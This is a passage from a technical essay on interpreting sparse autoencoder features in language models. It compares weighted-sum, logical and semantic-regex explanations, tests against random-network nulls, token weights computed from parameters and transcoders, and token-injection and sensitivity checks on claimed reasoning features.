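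Absence rules also barely affect the scores because of how the examples are chosen. Texts with the highest activations will rarely contain the distractor, and few random texts will contain both the skip-gram and the distractor, so an explanation that left out "except with twitter" would score almost as well. Yet 5–25% of the texts with a skip-gram pattern also contained its distractor, and activations were lower on average in those texts. When Friedman and colleagues put one to four copies of a distractor at the start of a text, the activation fell further as they added more.

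It is unclear how common such rules are. The paper reports them in over a fourth of features in its abstract, in over a third in its introduction, and in the majority of features with skip-gram rules in its results. The test is also rough because it checks only each latent's highest-scoring pair of tokens.

### Semantic regexes

Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*, designed a small language for describing latents, based on the patterns that programmers use to search text. They inspected thousands of latents by hand and added a new element whenever a recurring pattern called for one. The three basic elements are:

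| Element | What it matches | Example |
|---|---|---|
| symbol | an exact string | "color" |
| lexeme | the grammatical forms of a word | "color", "colors", "coloring" |
| field | anything in a category | "red" and "blue", for the field of colors |

Elements can form sequences or alternatives, and some can be optional. A context can restrict an element to one kind of text, such as political text. The description of a latent that fires on variants of "expected to" is [:lexeme expect:][:symbol to:].

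GPT-4o-mini wrote each description from a latent's ten strongest examples. It also wrote plain-English descriptions using two established methods, and it judged all the descriptions. Boggust and colleagues compared them on six measures, using three autoencoders, one for GPT-2 small and two for Gemma 2 2B, with 100 latents from every layer. They conclude that descriptions in the new language are as accurate as those in English.

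The statistical support for this is less consistent than the conclusion suggests. The paper reports that semantic regexes passed a test for being at most 5% worse than English in five of the 18 combinations of measure and autoencoder. Three of these were for clarity, which measures whether text written to match the description activates the latent more than random text does. The regexes beat the weaker of the two English methods in nine combinations. In the remaining comparisons, the results don't rule out a loss of more than 5%.

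The differences in length and consistency are clearer. The median semantic regex had 41 characters, compared with 55 and 139 for the two English methods. Boggust and colleagues also generated descriptions repeatedly from different samples of the texts that activated the same latent. Semantic regexes were identical 33.6% of the time, compared with 12.2% and 0% for the English descriptions, so even in a restricted language the description usually changed with the examples.

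They also asked 24 AI experts to write three phrases that would activate a latent and one similar phrase that would not. For 9 of the 12 latents, the experts separated the activating phrases from the non-activating one at least as well with a semantic regex as with an English description. One failure involved a latent for days of the week in full sentences. Given only [:field days of the week:], many people wrote a single word such as "Monday", which barely activated the latent.

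Each form of explanation leaves something out:

| | Weighted sum | Logical formula | Semantic regex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different strengths for different words | yes | no | no |
| Exceptions | yes, with a negative weight | yes, with NOT | no symbol for "not" |
| Exactly one of two conditions | only with a pair column | yes | only by listing both cases |
| Word order | only with columns for earlier tokens | only with columns for earlier tokens | yes |
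| Checking by program | yes | yes | only for exact strings |

Fields give the new language most of its flexibility, but someone has to decide what belongs in each one. Boggust and colleagues give the example of a latent for famous musicians such as Taylor Swift. From the description [:field musician:], a reader would wrongly expect the latent to respond strongly to "guitarist" as well. A list of token weights would be longer but would make clear whether the latent responds to "guitarist".

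### Latents from untrained networks

Even an explanation with excellent scores may describe something the network never learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders on the trained models and on copies with random parameters. Some copies kept the original token embeddings, some had random embeddings too, and others used the models' parameters from before training. As a control, they ran the trained model but gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred.

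They sampled 100 latents from each autoencoder. Llama 3.1 70B described each latent from its strongest examples, then judged which highlighted tokens in other examples really activated it. The ranking scores were often similar for trained and random networks. In the largest model, the two sets of scores overlapped, while the control's scores stayed near chance.

A random network can do this well because it still processes each token consistently. If a token's embedding is a mixture of a few sparse properties, x = Dz, multiplying it by any matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, a mixture of the same properties in new directions. An autoencoder can therefore find latents for "told" or "example" in an untrained network. Heap and colleagues also found signs in toy models that random layers can make data look sparser than it was, but they did not determine which effect matters more.

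If a latent fires only on "told", the weighted sum 2 × told predicts it equally well in a trained and an untrained network. The explanation is correct in both cases, but its accuracy is not evidence that training produced the feature. Token terms should fit random networks especially well, although Heap and colleagues did not fit any weighted sums.

Heap and colleagues do not claim that autoencoders find nothing more in trained networks. They also report a measure that separates the two. For each latent, they calculated how its total activation in its strongest examples was divided among tokens. If token j has a share pⱼ, the entropy is

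H = −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ

This entropy is 0 for a latent that fires on only one token and about 2.1 for one that fires equally on eight. In trained models, the average entropy rose in later layers. In random models, it tended to be lower and did not rise in the same way. The control also had high entropy, because its latents couldn't respond consistently to any token. A latent that both responds to many tokens and has an accurate description is therefore better evidence of learning than one with only one of these properties.

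Bricken and colleagues had run a similar check on their one-layer model by shuffling the entries of each weight matrix. The autoencoder still found many single-token latents, such as ones for "span", "file" and "nature". Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of code or LaTeX, and the researchers could not find sensible descriptions for them. Automatic description scores did distinguish trained from random weights in that model. Heap and colleagues saw a similar gap for the smallest Pythia models, but it was narrower in larger ones. They also cite a study of chess-playing transformers in which autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones.

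Another argument in defense of autoencoders is that they are trained only on the activations at one layer, so any sensible match between when a latent fires and how it affects the output can't come from the training text alone. Bricken and colleagues found such matches for the script and base64 latents. In a wider test, a language model used descriptions based on activations to guess which output tokens each latent or neuron would promote. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, where chance is 50%.

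### Testing against a null

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found locations that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures, because it tested many locations without correcting for chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability methods produce similar artifacts, and that every finding should beat the result of the same analysis on a network without the relevant mechanism.

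The proposed test is simple. Choose a score, compute it for the real network, and repeat the whole analysis on B randomized networks. If c of them score at least as high as the real one, the p-value is

p = (1 + c) / (B + 1)

If none of 20 random networks does at least as well as the real one, p is 1/21, or 0.048. If three do, p is 4/21, or 0.19.

The paper applies this to probes on BERT, using 100 random copies. Probes for whether a film review was positive beat random guessing at every layer, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies. Probes for part of speech did significantly better than those on the random copies only in the middle layers. The other layers still contain information about part of speech, much of it already present in the token embeddings, but the probes' accuracy on those layers is not evidence that training put it there.

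A latent from the trained network has no counterpart in an autoencoder trained on a random network, so a fair comparison would fit sums to a random sample of latents from each and compare the average scores. It should compare both the total R² and the gain from adding tags to a token-only fit. A random network might show some gain too, because its attention layers mix in earlier tokens and a preceding "the" makes a noun more likely, so the trained network's gain would have to be larger.

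Another control takes less compute because it needs no second network. It shuffles a feature's activations among occurrences of the same token and refits the sum. Shuffling preserves each token's average activation, so the token-only ceiling stays about the same, but it removes any link between activation and context. If the past-tense tag still improves the held-out fit by as much as before, the tag was only summarizing a list of verbs. Unlike the random network, which tests the effect of training, this control tests whether the feature depends on context.

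Large surveys also need the correction for multiple comparisons that was missing from the salmon study. If a researcher compared each of 16,000 latents with 20 random scores, about 760 would beat all 20 by chance even if none differed from random.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats chance findings as the easier part of the problem. The harder part is that several incompatible explanations can fit a network equally well, and a null test can't show which is right. For the digit latent from earlier, an explanation with one digit tag and another with nine digit tokens would beat a random network by the same margin. The paper recommends reporting all the explanations that fit instead of picking one. It adds that even realists, who hold that a network implements one particular algorithm, need evidence that singles that algorithm out.

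### A close fit that misses the network's advantage

A linear model can also match a trained network closely and still miss what makes the network better than a simple model. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained small networks on ordinary tables of data. He then fitted one linear model to the true answers and another, the surrogate, to the network's predictions. On medical insurance costs, the surrogate had an R² of 0.92 with the network. Against the true costs, the R² values were:

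| Model | R² on true costs |
|---|---|
| network | 0.87 |
| linear model fitted to the true costs | 0.78 |
| linear surrogate fitted to the network | 0.67 |

The surrogate reproduced most of the network's behavior but none of its advantage over a plain linear model. Part of this is unavoidable, because least squares finds the best linear predictor of the costs on the data it uses, and no linear surrogate can do better on that data.

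The size of the gap between the two linear models, 0.11, is more surprising. If all three scores came from exact fits on the same data, it would mean that about 85% of the network's squared error was linear in its inputs. A well-trained network should have learned most of that linear part, so the fitting procedure or the choice of test data may have widened the gap.

A second experiment avoids this difficulty because it compares the surrogate with the network alone. Eshbaugh trained on California house prices from areas in the middle 80% of incomes. The surrogate's R² with the network was about 0.65 in both this group and the richest 10%. Yet its typical error on the true prices was 0.199 larger than the network's in the middle group and 0.086 smaller in the richest group.

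These are small networks for predicting prices, and the surrogate imitates their final output instead of an internal feature, but the same arithmetic applies to a latent. The narrow sum in the first table also had an R² of 0.92, and it was wrong at all 90 weak positions. If later layers use the latent mainly at those positions, the sum leaves out the 8% of variance that matters to them, and only a test inside the running network could show this.

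## Token weights computed from the network's parameters

The token weights so far came from running the model on many documents and finding the weighted sum that best matched the feature's activations. Token weights can also be computed without any text. The network stores a feature's input weights and a vector for every token, and multiplying the two gives a weight for each token in the vocabulary. These weights describe part of how the network computes the feature, so comparing them with a fitted sum can show whether the sum resembles the mechanism or only predicts its result.

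### From an embedding to a token weight

In GPT-2 small, a token's embedding e, the fixed vector that stands for it, has 768 numbers. Take a neuron whose only input is this vector. Before the activation function, its value is

w·e + v

This is already a linear explanation with one term per token. The constant is v, and each token's weight is w·e. Suppose embeddings had only three numbers and w = (2, −1, 0). If the embedding of "␣was" is (1.5, −0.5, 0.2), its weight is 3 + 0.5 + 0 = 3.5. If the embedding of "␣dog" is (0.1, 0.4, 0.9), its weight is 0.2 − 0.4 + 0 = −0.2.

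Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, use the term "de-embedding" for the full list of a feature's token weights. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small, the tokens with the highest weights were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", all pieces of European surnames.

Unlike the weights from a sparse fit, hardly any of these weights are zero. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens but only 768 dimensions, so the token embeddings can't all be at right angles to each other, and even unrelated tokens get small positive or negative weights. In practice, people look only at the tokens with the most positive and most negative weights.

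### Layer normalization and attention

Before the vector x enters an MLP layer, layer normalization subtracts the mean of its entries, divides by their standard deviation s, and rescales the result with learned constants. The subtraction and rescaling work the same way at every position, so they can be built into w and v, but s changes from position to position. A token with w·e = 6 and s = 3 contributes 2, while one with w·e = 5 and s = 2 contributes 2.5, so ranking the two by w·e alone would put them in the wrong order. Dunefsky and colleagues treat s as a constant, which they estimate from the vector's length before and after normalization.

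Attention is a bigger complication because every MLP layer in GPT-2 comes after an attention layer, so even first-layer neurons receive information from earlier tokens. The Pythia models run each attention layer and MLP layer in parallel, so their first MLP layer receives only the current token's embedding. A first-layer neuron in these models therefore always has the same activation on the same token, and a sum with one weight per token can match it perfectly.

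An attention head multiplies the vector at each position by a fixed matrix V before averaging. If the vector at some position is y and the head gives it a share α of its attention, the contribution to the feature is

α × w·(Vy)

Replacing y with each token's embedding gives a second list of token weights, which measure what the head would pass on if it attended to that token. GPT-2 small has 12 heads per layer, so a first-layer feature has 13 lists, one for the current token and one for each head. None of the lists includes α, which depends on the tokens at both positions and on the other tokens' attention scores. Dunefsky and colleagues hold α fixed at its value on a given text, so their analysis can show what a head carries over from "was", but not why the head attended to "was". *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which traces latents in the same way, describes the resulting effects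 as exact but notes that they leave out a latent's influence on the attention pattern.

### Crossing an MLP layer with a transcoder

In later layers, x also includes the output of earlier MLP layers. A token's influence through an MLP layer isn't a dot product, because each neuron applies a nonlinear activation function to its input. One could write the layer's output as a sum over its neurons, but GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons per layer, and many of them respond to several unrelated things.

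A transcoder is an approximate substitute for the layer with fewer active parts. It has the same form as an SAE, with latents f = ReLU(Wx + c) and one fixed direction d per latent, but it reproduces the layer's output instead of x. If a later feature has input weights w, latent j contributes

fⱼ × (dⱼ·w)

Only fⱼ depends on the text. The connection dⱼ·w is the same on every input, and latent j has its own token weights, so one can follow the chain back to the vocabulary. If the connection is 0.5 and the earlier latent is 4 on "caught", that latent adds 2 to the later one. (With transcoders that keep only the k largest latents, *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) points out that this linearity only holds for latents that were kept on the input in question.)

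Dunefsky and colleagues followed such a chain on prompts like "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", which GPT-2 small has to continue with a later year. They took the transcoder latents in a late layer whose activations varied most over these prompts and traced them back, through one attention head, to first-layer latents. Two-digit numbers were among the tokens with the highest weights, even though they make up only 100 of some 50,000 tokens. The weights also matched the latents' effects on the prediction, as they were highest for start years where the latent makes later years more likely and earlier ones less likely.

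They also picked latents at random from the ninth of GPT-2 small's 12 layers and tried to work out what each one responds to without looking at any text. For one latent, the chain led to semicolons on the current token, with surnames, years and an opening bracket before it. They guessed that it fires on semicolons inside citations, and the examples that activated it most strongly confirmed this. In another attempt, the latent depended on many earlier tokens through attention, and the evidence wrongly pointed to phrases about estimated amounts.

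The most instructive case is a latent that depended almost entirely on the current token. The tokens behind it included "caught", "captured" and "catch", so Dunefsky and colleagues expected a latent for past-tense synonyms of "to catch". In fact, the strongest examples were all forms of "caught", and in all of them it was a participle, as in "was caught". They then ran two test sentences through the original model and through a copy with transcoders in place of all the earlier MLP layers:

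| Text | Original model | With transcoders |
|---|---|---|
| He was caught | 19.97 | 16.45 |
| He caught the ball | 0.81 | 9.00 |

The real latent is about 25 times as strong on the first sentence as on the second, but in the copy it is less than twice as strong. Token weights on "caught" cannot distinguish the sentences, because the word's embedding is the same in both. Here the transcoders also lost most of the contextual information that the real MLP layers use. Weights traced through a transcoder therefore describe the transcoder itself, and they describe the network only to the extent that the transcoder approximates it well.

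Token weights may also describe transcoder latents less well than they describe SAE latents. Dunefsky and colleagues inspected 50 random latents of each kind from the same layer of Pythia-410M, without knowing which were which. They could interpret 41 transcoder latents and 38 SAE latents, but only 6 transcoder latents seemed to fire on a single token regardless of context, compared with 16 SAE latents.

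### Approximating the MLP layer by a straight line

For SAE latents that come after an MLP layer, some of the same researchers had earlier tried a method that doesn't require training a substitute for the layer. They took the gradient g of the latent's value with respect to x at a position where the latent fires strongly. Near that position, the value is roughly a constant plus g·x, so g can be used as w, and each token's weight is g·e.

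One of their cases was a latent in a one-layer model that fires on "'t", as in "doesn't". The token with the highest weight was "'t", followed by misspelled contractions such as "didnt" and by words like "not". In one example, attention to other tokens contributed only 0.34 in total under the approximation, excluding the marker that starts the text. But when they replaced the attention layer's output with its output from a text where the latent was off, the latent's value changed by 1.12. The two numbers don't measure quite the same thing, but the approximation evidently missed part of attention's effect. They attribute this to the curvature of the MLP layer, which the experiment includes and the linear approximation leaves out.

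The computed weights for another latent put the Hindi letter ह near the top, although the latent had appeared to fire only on an opening bracket followed by a quotation mark. When the researchers gave the model a text containing the letter, the latent fired on it, but less strongly. The strongest examples from a large sample of text had not shown this, and a regression would also have missed it unless the letter was in the fitting sample.

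However, a list of tokens can look sensible without matching how the network behaves. For a latent that fires on "it is", treating the normalization as constant put "is" at the top of the list, while including the normalization's gradient gave mostly uninterpretable tokens. But the second version agreed with the effects of setting parts of the network to zero, and the first failed that test completely.

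The gradient also varies by position. For a latent in a two-layer model, gradients from 24 strongly activating positions were fairly similar, with an average cosine of 0.70 (1 means the same direction), but the average was only 0.31 for 24 weakly activating positions. Weights from this method therefore better reflect what strengthens an already active latent than what activates it.

### Weights for whole autoencoders

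The calculation takes little enough compute to run on every latent. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* does this for SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. It multiplies each latent's encoder weights by the token embeddings to get input weights. It also multiplies the latent's decoder direction by the matrix that produces next-token scores, to find which tokens the latent makes more or less likely.

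A list counts as coherent if it passes three tests. The top ten tokens must be spelled alike, their embeddings must be similar, and the scores of the top 100 must be concentrated on a few tokens. Averaged over layers, about 25% of the latents in both Gemma models had coherent input weights, and 9% of those in Llama. These shares depend heavily on the cut-offs for the tests, which were set at the median of one layer. The share for Gemma-2-2B fell from 49% with the loosest cut-offs tried to under 3% with the strictest.

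The pattern over depth was more stable. In Llama, coherent input weights were very common in the first layers and almost absent after the first third of the network, which fits the surveys that found token features mainly near the input. In Gemma, the share fell in the middle layers but rose again towards the end. This rise is probably because Gemma uses the same vectors for input and output tokens, not because late latents respond to the current token. When the model is about to predict "ice", x in a late layer points partly along the embedding of "ice". A latent that responds to this direction gets a high computed input weight for "ice", even though it fires on the word before.

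The evidence for the input weights is also thinner than for the output weights. A language model agreed closely with the three tests about which lists were coherent, but it saw only the top five tokens and no activations. Ablations confirmed that the latents affect the output tokens in question, but as the paper acknowledges, setting a latent to zero can't show what activates it. The spelling test would tend to reject grammatical features. A past-tense latent whose top tokens were "said", "went" and "took" would probably fail, even if a tag described it well.

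*Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) adds the missing check for transcoder latents. Its method, WeightLens, first selects tokens whose computed weight is an outlier, at least 4 standard deviations from the mean for GPT-2. It then adds tokens from strongly connected latents in earlier layers. Finally, it runs the model on each candidate and drops those that don't activate the latent. This last step matters because one or two of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would exceed the mean by that much even if the weights were meaningless and followed a bell curve. The researchers report that the descriptions match or exceed those from existing methods for latents that don't depend on context. For latents that do, they concede that no stable list of tokens exists.

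Connections between latents have the same noise problem. Golimblevskaia and colleagues cite 2025 work by Ameisen and others, who found that some connections in the raw weights made sense but that interference from unrelated latents was a major obstacle. One remedy is to average the contributions over a dataset, but the averages often differed a lot from the raw weights. They also depended on the dataset, and computed weights were supposed to avoid depending on text. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) shows that a transcoder can be seen as splitting the MLP layer's own parameters into simpler components.

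### Comparing computed and fitted weights

For a fair comparison with computed weights, the regression should be fitted to the feature's value before the cut-off at zero, because the computed weights apply to that value. If the regression includes tags, the comparison should use each token's total prediction instead of its weight alone, because part of that prediction comes from the tags. Both lists should also be shifted to have the same average, because adding a number to every token's weight and subtracting it from the constant leaves the predictions unchanged.

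Now split the feature's value before the cut-off into a constant, the part that comes directly from the current token's embedding, and a remainder R for everything that arrives through attention, earlier MLP layers and position. Leaving normalization aside, the average over all occurrences of token t is

E[value | t] = v + w·eₜ + E[R | t]

With enough data, an unpenalised fit with one weight per token predicts exactly this average. The gap between fitted and computed weights is therefore E[R | t], the average contribution of everything except the direct route. If the gap is close to zero for all the important tokens, the sum describes both the mechanism and the activations. Such agreement is strong evidence because the computed weights don't depend on the text sample or the penalty. However, contributions in R could cancel out on average. Agreement also doesn't show that the feature is useful,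 because it would be just as likely in an untrained network.

A token's fitted weight can differ from its computed weight for several reasons. One is that the token often appears in a context the latent responds to. Suppose an attention head adds 2 to a latent whenever the previous token is "␣United", and the current token adds nothing. If 80% of occurrences of "␣States" follow "␣United", the fitted weight for "␣States" will be about 1.6 higher than the computed one. The fit predicts the latent's activation well on ordinary text, but the latent is responding to the previous token.

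Attention can also carry information about the current token. The linearization project found a head that attended mainly to "is" at its own position and added to a latent for "is" in religious and political texts. This contribution comes from the current token, but it appears in the head's list of token weights, not the direct list. Multiplying the head's list by its typical attention and adding the result to the direct list should account for the missing contribution.

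The last cause is a nonlinearity between the embedding and the feature. The top contributor to the "caught" latent was a latent in the previous layer, whose strongest connections led back to first-layer latents for "caught" and "catch". A token can strongly activate a late feature through such a path even if its direct weight is near zero. Running the token through the model on its own includes the nonlinear steps, so it can be used to distinguish this case from "␣States", whose weight depends on the neighboring token.

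### Why tags have no computed weight

This check doesn't work for a tag's weight, because tags have no embedding. The network's input consists of tokens and their positions, so its parameters include a vector for "␣was" but none for "past tense".

The nearest substitute is a difference of averages. For past-tense verbs, this is their mean computed weight minus the mean for all other tokens, which equals the product of w and the difference between the two groups' average embeddings. This works well for capital letters and digits, because the token determines the tag. The computed weights also show whether a tag is a fair summary. If all ten digits have weights near 1, "digit" describes them accurately, although the parameters contain only the ten separate weights.

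For a tag that depends on the sentence, the average leaves out the effect of context. The invented latent from earlier was 2 on "set" as a verb and 0 on "set" as a noun. Both uses have the same embedding and therefore the same computed weight. The difference has to come from the preceding words, such as "she" or "a", through attention and the MLP layers after it. If some earlier latent fired on exactly the past-tense verbs, its connection to the feature would approximate the tag's weight well. But Bondielli and colleagues needed dozens of latents to cover verbs, so the tag's influence may be spread over many connections. When Dunefsky and colleagues looked for the source of the participle distinction in "He was caught", they found that a first-layer latent for "was" contributed through an early attention head, but only mildly, and the transcoders had already lost most of the distinction by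 then.

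## Tests that change the input

A sum fitted to ordinary text can give weight to a property that only occurs alongside the one the feature responds to, as "␣States" often follows "␣United". To separate the two, a researcher changes a word in the text, reruns the model and compares the feature's new activation with the sum's prediction.

The prediction is easy to work out, because an edit only switches some indicators on and others off. For the first invented sum, 0.1 + 2.0 × (past tense) + 1.4 × (token is "␣was") + 0.5 × (capital letter), four edits look like this:

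| Edit | Predicted activation on the target word | What the edit tests |
|---|---|---|
| "She was" → "She had" | 3.5 → 2.1 | the extra weight on "␣was" |
| "She had" → "She has" | 2.1 → 0.1 | the past-tense weight |
| "Every day they read" → "Yesterday they read" | 0.1 → 2.1 | the past-tense weight, with the word unchanged |
| "␣was" inserted into a shopping list | 3.5 | whether the word needs its usual context |

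Linguists call two sentences that differ in a single respect a minimal pair. The second edit isn't quite minimal, because it changes the token as well as the tense, and the latent might be responding to "had" itself. The third edit keeps the token, but a GPT-style model can't use later words, so the sentences have to differ before "read", and the latent might be responding to "Yesterday". A further sentence, "Yesterday they had to read", helps separate the effect of tense from that of "Yesterday", because it keeps "Yesterday" but makes "read" an infinitive. If the activation on "read" falls back to about 0.1, tense is the better explanation. Any one pair may be peculiar, so the comparison should cover many verbs and openings.

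Edits can also test whether the terms' effects are additive. The sum predicts that capitalizing either "was" or "had" raises the feature's activation by 0.5. If the increase is 0.5 for one and 2 for the other, no choice of weights for these terms can be right, although R² on ordinary text could still be high because capitalized verbs are rare.

### Injecting trigger tokens

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports a large test based on the fourth edit, putting a token where it doesn't belong. Several groups had searched for "reasoning features" by comparing latent activations on text that works through a problem step by step with activations on other text. But the two kinds of text also differ in vocabulary. Worked solutions often contain "wait", "so" and "let", and a latent for any of these words would pass the comparison.

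Ma and colleagues first repeated that search. They took 1,000 passages of reasoning and 1,000 of ordinary web text, each 64 tokens long, and scored a latent on each passage by its highest activation there. They measured the difference between two sets of passages with Cohen's d:

d = (difference between the two means) / (pooled standard deviation)

For each combination of model, layer and reasoning dataset, the researchers kept the 100 latents with the highest d. For each latent, they ranked the tokens in the reasoning text by its mean activation on them. They then inserted three of the ten highest-ranked tokens into web passages and compared 500 altered passages with 500 unaltered ones. They tried eight versions of this test. Some put the tokens at the front, scattered them or replaced existing words with them, while others inserted two- or three-token sequences. Each latent's result is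 its largest d across the eight versions.

Ma and colleagues call a latent token-driven if d is at least 0.8, partially token-driven from 0.5 and weakly token-driven from 0.2. Adding up their counts gives the share of latents that pass each cut-off:

| Models | d ≥ 0.8 | d ≥ 0.5 | d ≥ 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (4B and 12B) and a DeepSeek-R1 distillation, 14 combinations | 23–66% | 29–75% | 45–90% |
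| Llama 3.1 8B, 2 combinations | 26–37% | 43–55% | 67–83% |
| Gemma 2 (2B and 9B), 4 combinations | 1–8% | 8–20% | 43–56% |

The main result is the 45–90% in the first row (59–94% in an earlier version of the paper). In 8 of those 14 combinations, the average d from injection was larger than the average d between real reasoning and web text. So a few injected words often moved these latents at least as far as actual reasoning did, though the comparison favors injection because it uses the best of eight attempts.

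Someone who believes in these features could object that the lowest cut-off, a d of 0.2, is a small effect. If activations followed a bell curve, an altered passage would have a higher activation than an unaltered one only 56% of the time, compared with 71% at a d of 0.8. For Gemma 2, nearly all the latents that pass do so at the lower cut-offs. Even the best of eight attempts would seldom reach 0.2 by chance, though, because the standard error of d is about 0.06 with 500 passages in each group.

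The position of the inserted tokens matters too. Ma and colleagues break down the results by method only for layer 22 of Gemma 3 12B on mathematics, where putting the tokens at the front had the largest effect for about 70% of latents. Tokens at the front have no web text before them, so their activations can't depend on it. This shows that the tokens can activate the latent without any reasoning around them, but it is weaker evidence about how the latent responds to the same tokens in the middle of web text. A comparison with passages given three random tokens would also show how much of the effect comes from disturbing the text.

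For the same combination, Ma and colleagues report how strong the activations were:

| Passages | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| web text | 417 | 26 |
| web text with injected tokens | 550 | 69 |
| reasoning text | 558 | 144 |

Injection closes 94% of the gap between web text and reasoning when measured by the mean, but only 36% when measured by the median. A few latents with very large activations probably dominate the mean, and the tokens seem to be only part of what a typical latent responds to. Injection also affected fewer latents in this combination than in any of the other 13 main combinations, so those may look more lexical.

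### Latents that injection did not explain

Some latents barely reacted to any of the eight methods. Ma and colleagues looked for counterexamples for up to 20 of these latents from each combination. They had Gemini 3 Pro guess what each latent detects, write text that fits the guess but contains no reasoning, and paraphrase the reasoning passages that had activated the latent most. A non-reasoning text counted against the latent if it produced at least half of the latent's maximum activation on reasoning text, and a paraphrase counted against it if activation stayed below 5% of that maximum. None of the 248 latents tested in the 14 main combinations qualified as a genuine reasoning feature.

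One latent looked like a detector of planning, but it also fired on a text about tourists who must first cross a jungle and then a river to reach a temple. Another fired on instructions for wrapping plates "separately" and cups "individually". Both are good examples of latents that respond to phrasing, though one could fairly answer that a route or a packing procedure is a plan, and the paper's earlier version lists deliberative planning among the reasoning processes. Some of the paraphrases are debatable in the other direction. One replaces a worked subtraction about stickers with a short summary of how to solve it, which arguably describes the reasoning without doing it.

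A more basic reply is that a cue word can be legitimate evidence. "Wait" often does mark a change of mind, and a latent that tracked changes of mind could reasonably respond to it. Ma and colleagues accept that wording can be part of how reasoning is expressed, that a latent might respond to both cues and reasoning, and that reasoning might be spread over many latents. They conclude that a difference in activation between two kinds of text is only a hypothesis about a latent, and that it needs tests like these before anyone names the latent after a mental process. That conclusion seems well supported, and it leaves open whether reasoning features exist.

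They also give a mathematical reason to expect cue latents. Suppose a cue has strength 1 along one direction, while the rest of the reasoning also has total strength 1 but varies randomly over 100 directions. Each of those directions then has a typical strength of only 0.1. If the sparsity penalty moves every value 0.3 closer to zero, stopping at zero, the cue keeps 0.7 and the other directions keep less than 0.3% of their combined squared strength. This calculation is highly idealized, and real reasoning may well have some stable directions, but it shows how a sparse code could keep the cue "wait" and lose most of the reasoning that accompanies it.

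### Token concentration

Ma and colleagues also measured the share of a latent's total activation over the reasoning text that falls on the 30 tokens with the highest mean activations. This token concentration was above 0.5 for 30–78% of the selected latents, depending on the combination, and its average ranged from 0.40 to 0.71.

Across the 14 combinations, the share of latents with a concentration above 0.5 had only a weak negative correlation, about −0.17, with the share that responded to injection. For example, layer 17 of Gemma 3 4B had the lowest average concentration on the mathematics data, but 90% of its latents there responded.

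Concentration is also a poor guide to how well a linear explanation would work. A latent that fires equally on 300 equally common past-tense verbs has a concentration of 0.1, although a single tag describes it perfectly. A latent that fires on one in a hundred occurrences of "so", and on nothing else, has a concentration of 1, but the token predicts it badly. To test whether token weights carry over to new contexts, one would fit them on reasoning text and compare the predicted activation on each injected token with the actual one. Ma and colleagues report the maximum activations in each passage, which aren't enough to test this.

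### False alarms and misses

An explanation can fit text that doesn't activate the feature or miss text that does, and finding both errors takes two sets of inputs. In 2023, Huang and colleagues built both sets for 300 neurons in GPT-2 XL, chosen from the roughly 1,700 whose GPT-4 descriptions had scored at least 0.8 under the method of Bills and colleagues. For the first set, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the description and put each one in a sentence. For the second, Huang and colleagues searched a large corpus for strings that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether each string fit the description.

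Neurons fired on only 64% of the strings that fit their descriptions, and only 50% of the strings that activated them fit the descriptions. The average F1 was 0.56, although these descriptions were among the best available. The correlation between the descriptions' original scores and these results was −0.1. However, the original scores all lay between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range makes a correlation hard to detect.

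In one error, a neuron for "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". In others, a neuron for four-digit years fired on 1959 but not on 2003, and one for reflexive pronouns fired on "themselves" but not on "herself". A linear explanation could handle such cases by giving the words separate weights. The test sentences also need to match. In the first example, "Wednesday" comes in the middle of its sentence and "Thursday" opens the other, so the two tokens differ in position and in whether they include a space, as well as in the day. Huang and colleagues used templates in which only one word changes, such as "The year after Y is", but only for their tests inside the network.

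The July issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a collection of preliminary notes from the company that develops the Claude models, has names for the two questions. Specificity is the chance that the concept is present when the feature fires. Sensitivity is the chance that the feature fires when the concept is present. (In medicine, specificity means something else, the chance that a test is negative in a healthy person.) The terms are easy to mix up, because Huang and colleagues treat the explanation as a prediction of the neuron, while others treat the feature as a detector of the concept, which swaps precision and recall:

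| Question | Explanation predicts the feature | Feature detects the concept | Anthropic's term |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the concept is present, how often does the feature fire? | precision | recall | sensitivity |
| When the feature fires, how often is the concept present? | recall | precision | specificity |

Sensitivity is harder to measure because someone has to find the concept in text without using the feature as a guide. Anthropic had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate 160,000 snippets of 128 tokens, from 0 to 10, for their relevance to each of four concepts. It then tested the Claude 3 Sonnet features it had earlier presented as examples of these concepts. The Golden Gate Bridge feature was too rare to test. The other three, for brain science, transit infrastructure and tourist attractions, did not fire on any token in most of the snippets rated 9 or 10. The brain-science feature did not fire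 anywhere in a passage about what stops nerve fibers from growing through scar tissue.

The features were still specific, since the concept was present in most places where they fired. Other features fired on some of the snippets they missed. For example, one tended to fire near the word "brain", where the original feature often did not. Anthropic's researchers suggest that several features may together represent a broad topic, but they could not account for every clear instance this way.

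This result also matters for the reasoning study. A feature that doesn't activate on clear neuroscience passages would probably fail a search for missed paraphrases, even though it has a good deal to do with neuroscience. A few misses therefore show that a latent detects reasoning incompletely, not that it is unrelated to reasoning, so the false alarms are stronger evidence against it.

### Feature absorption

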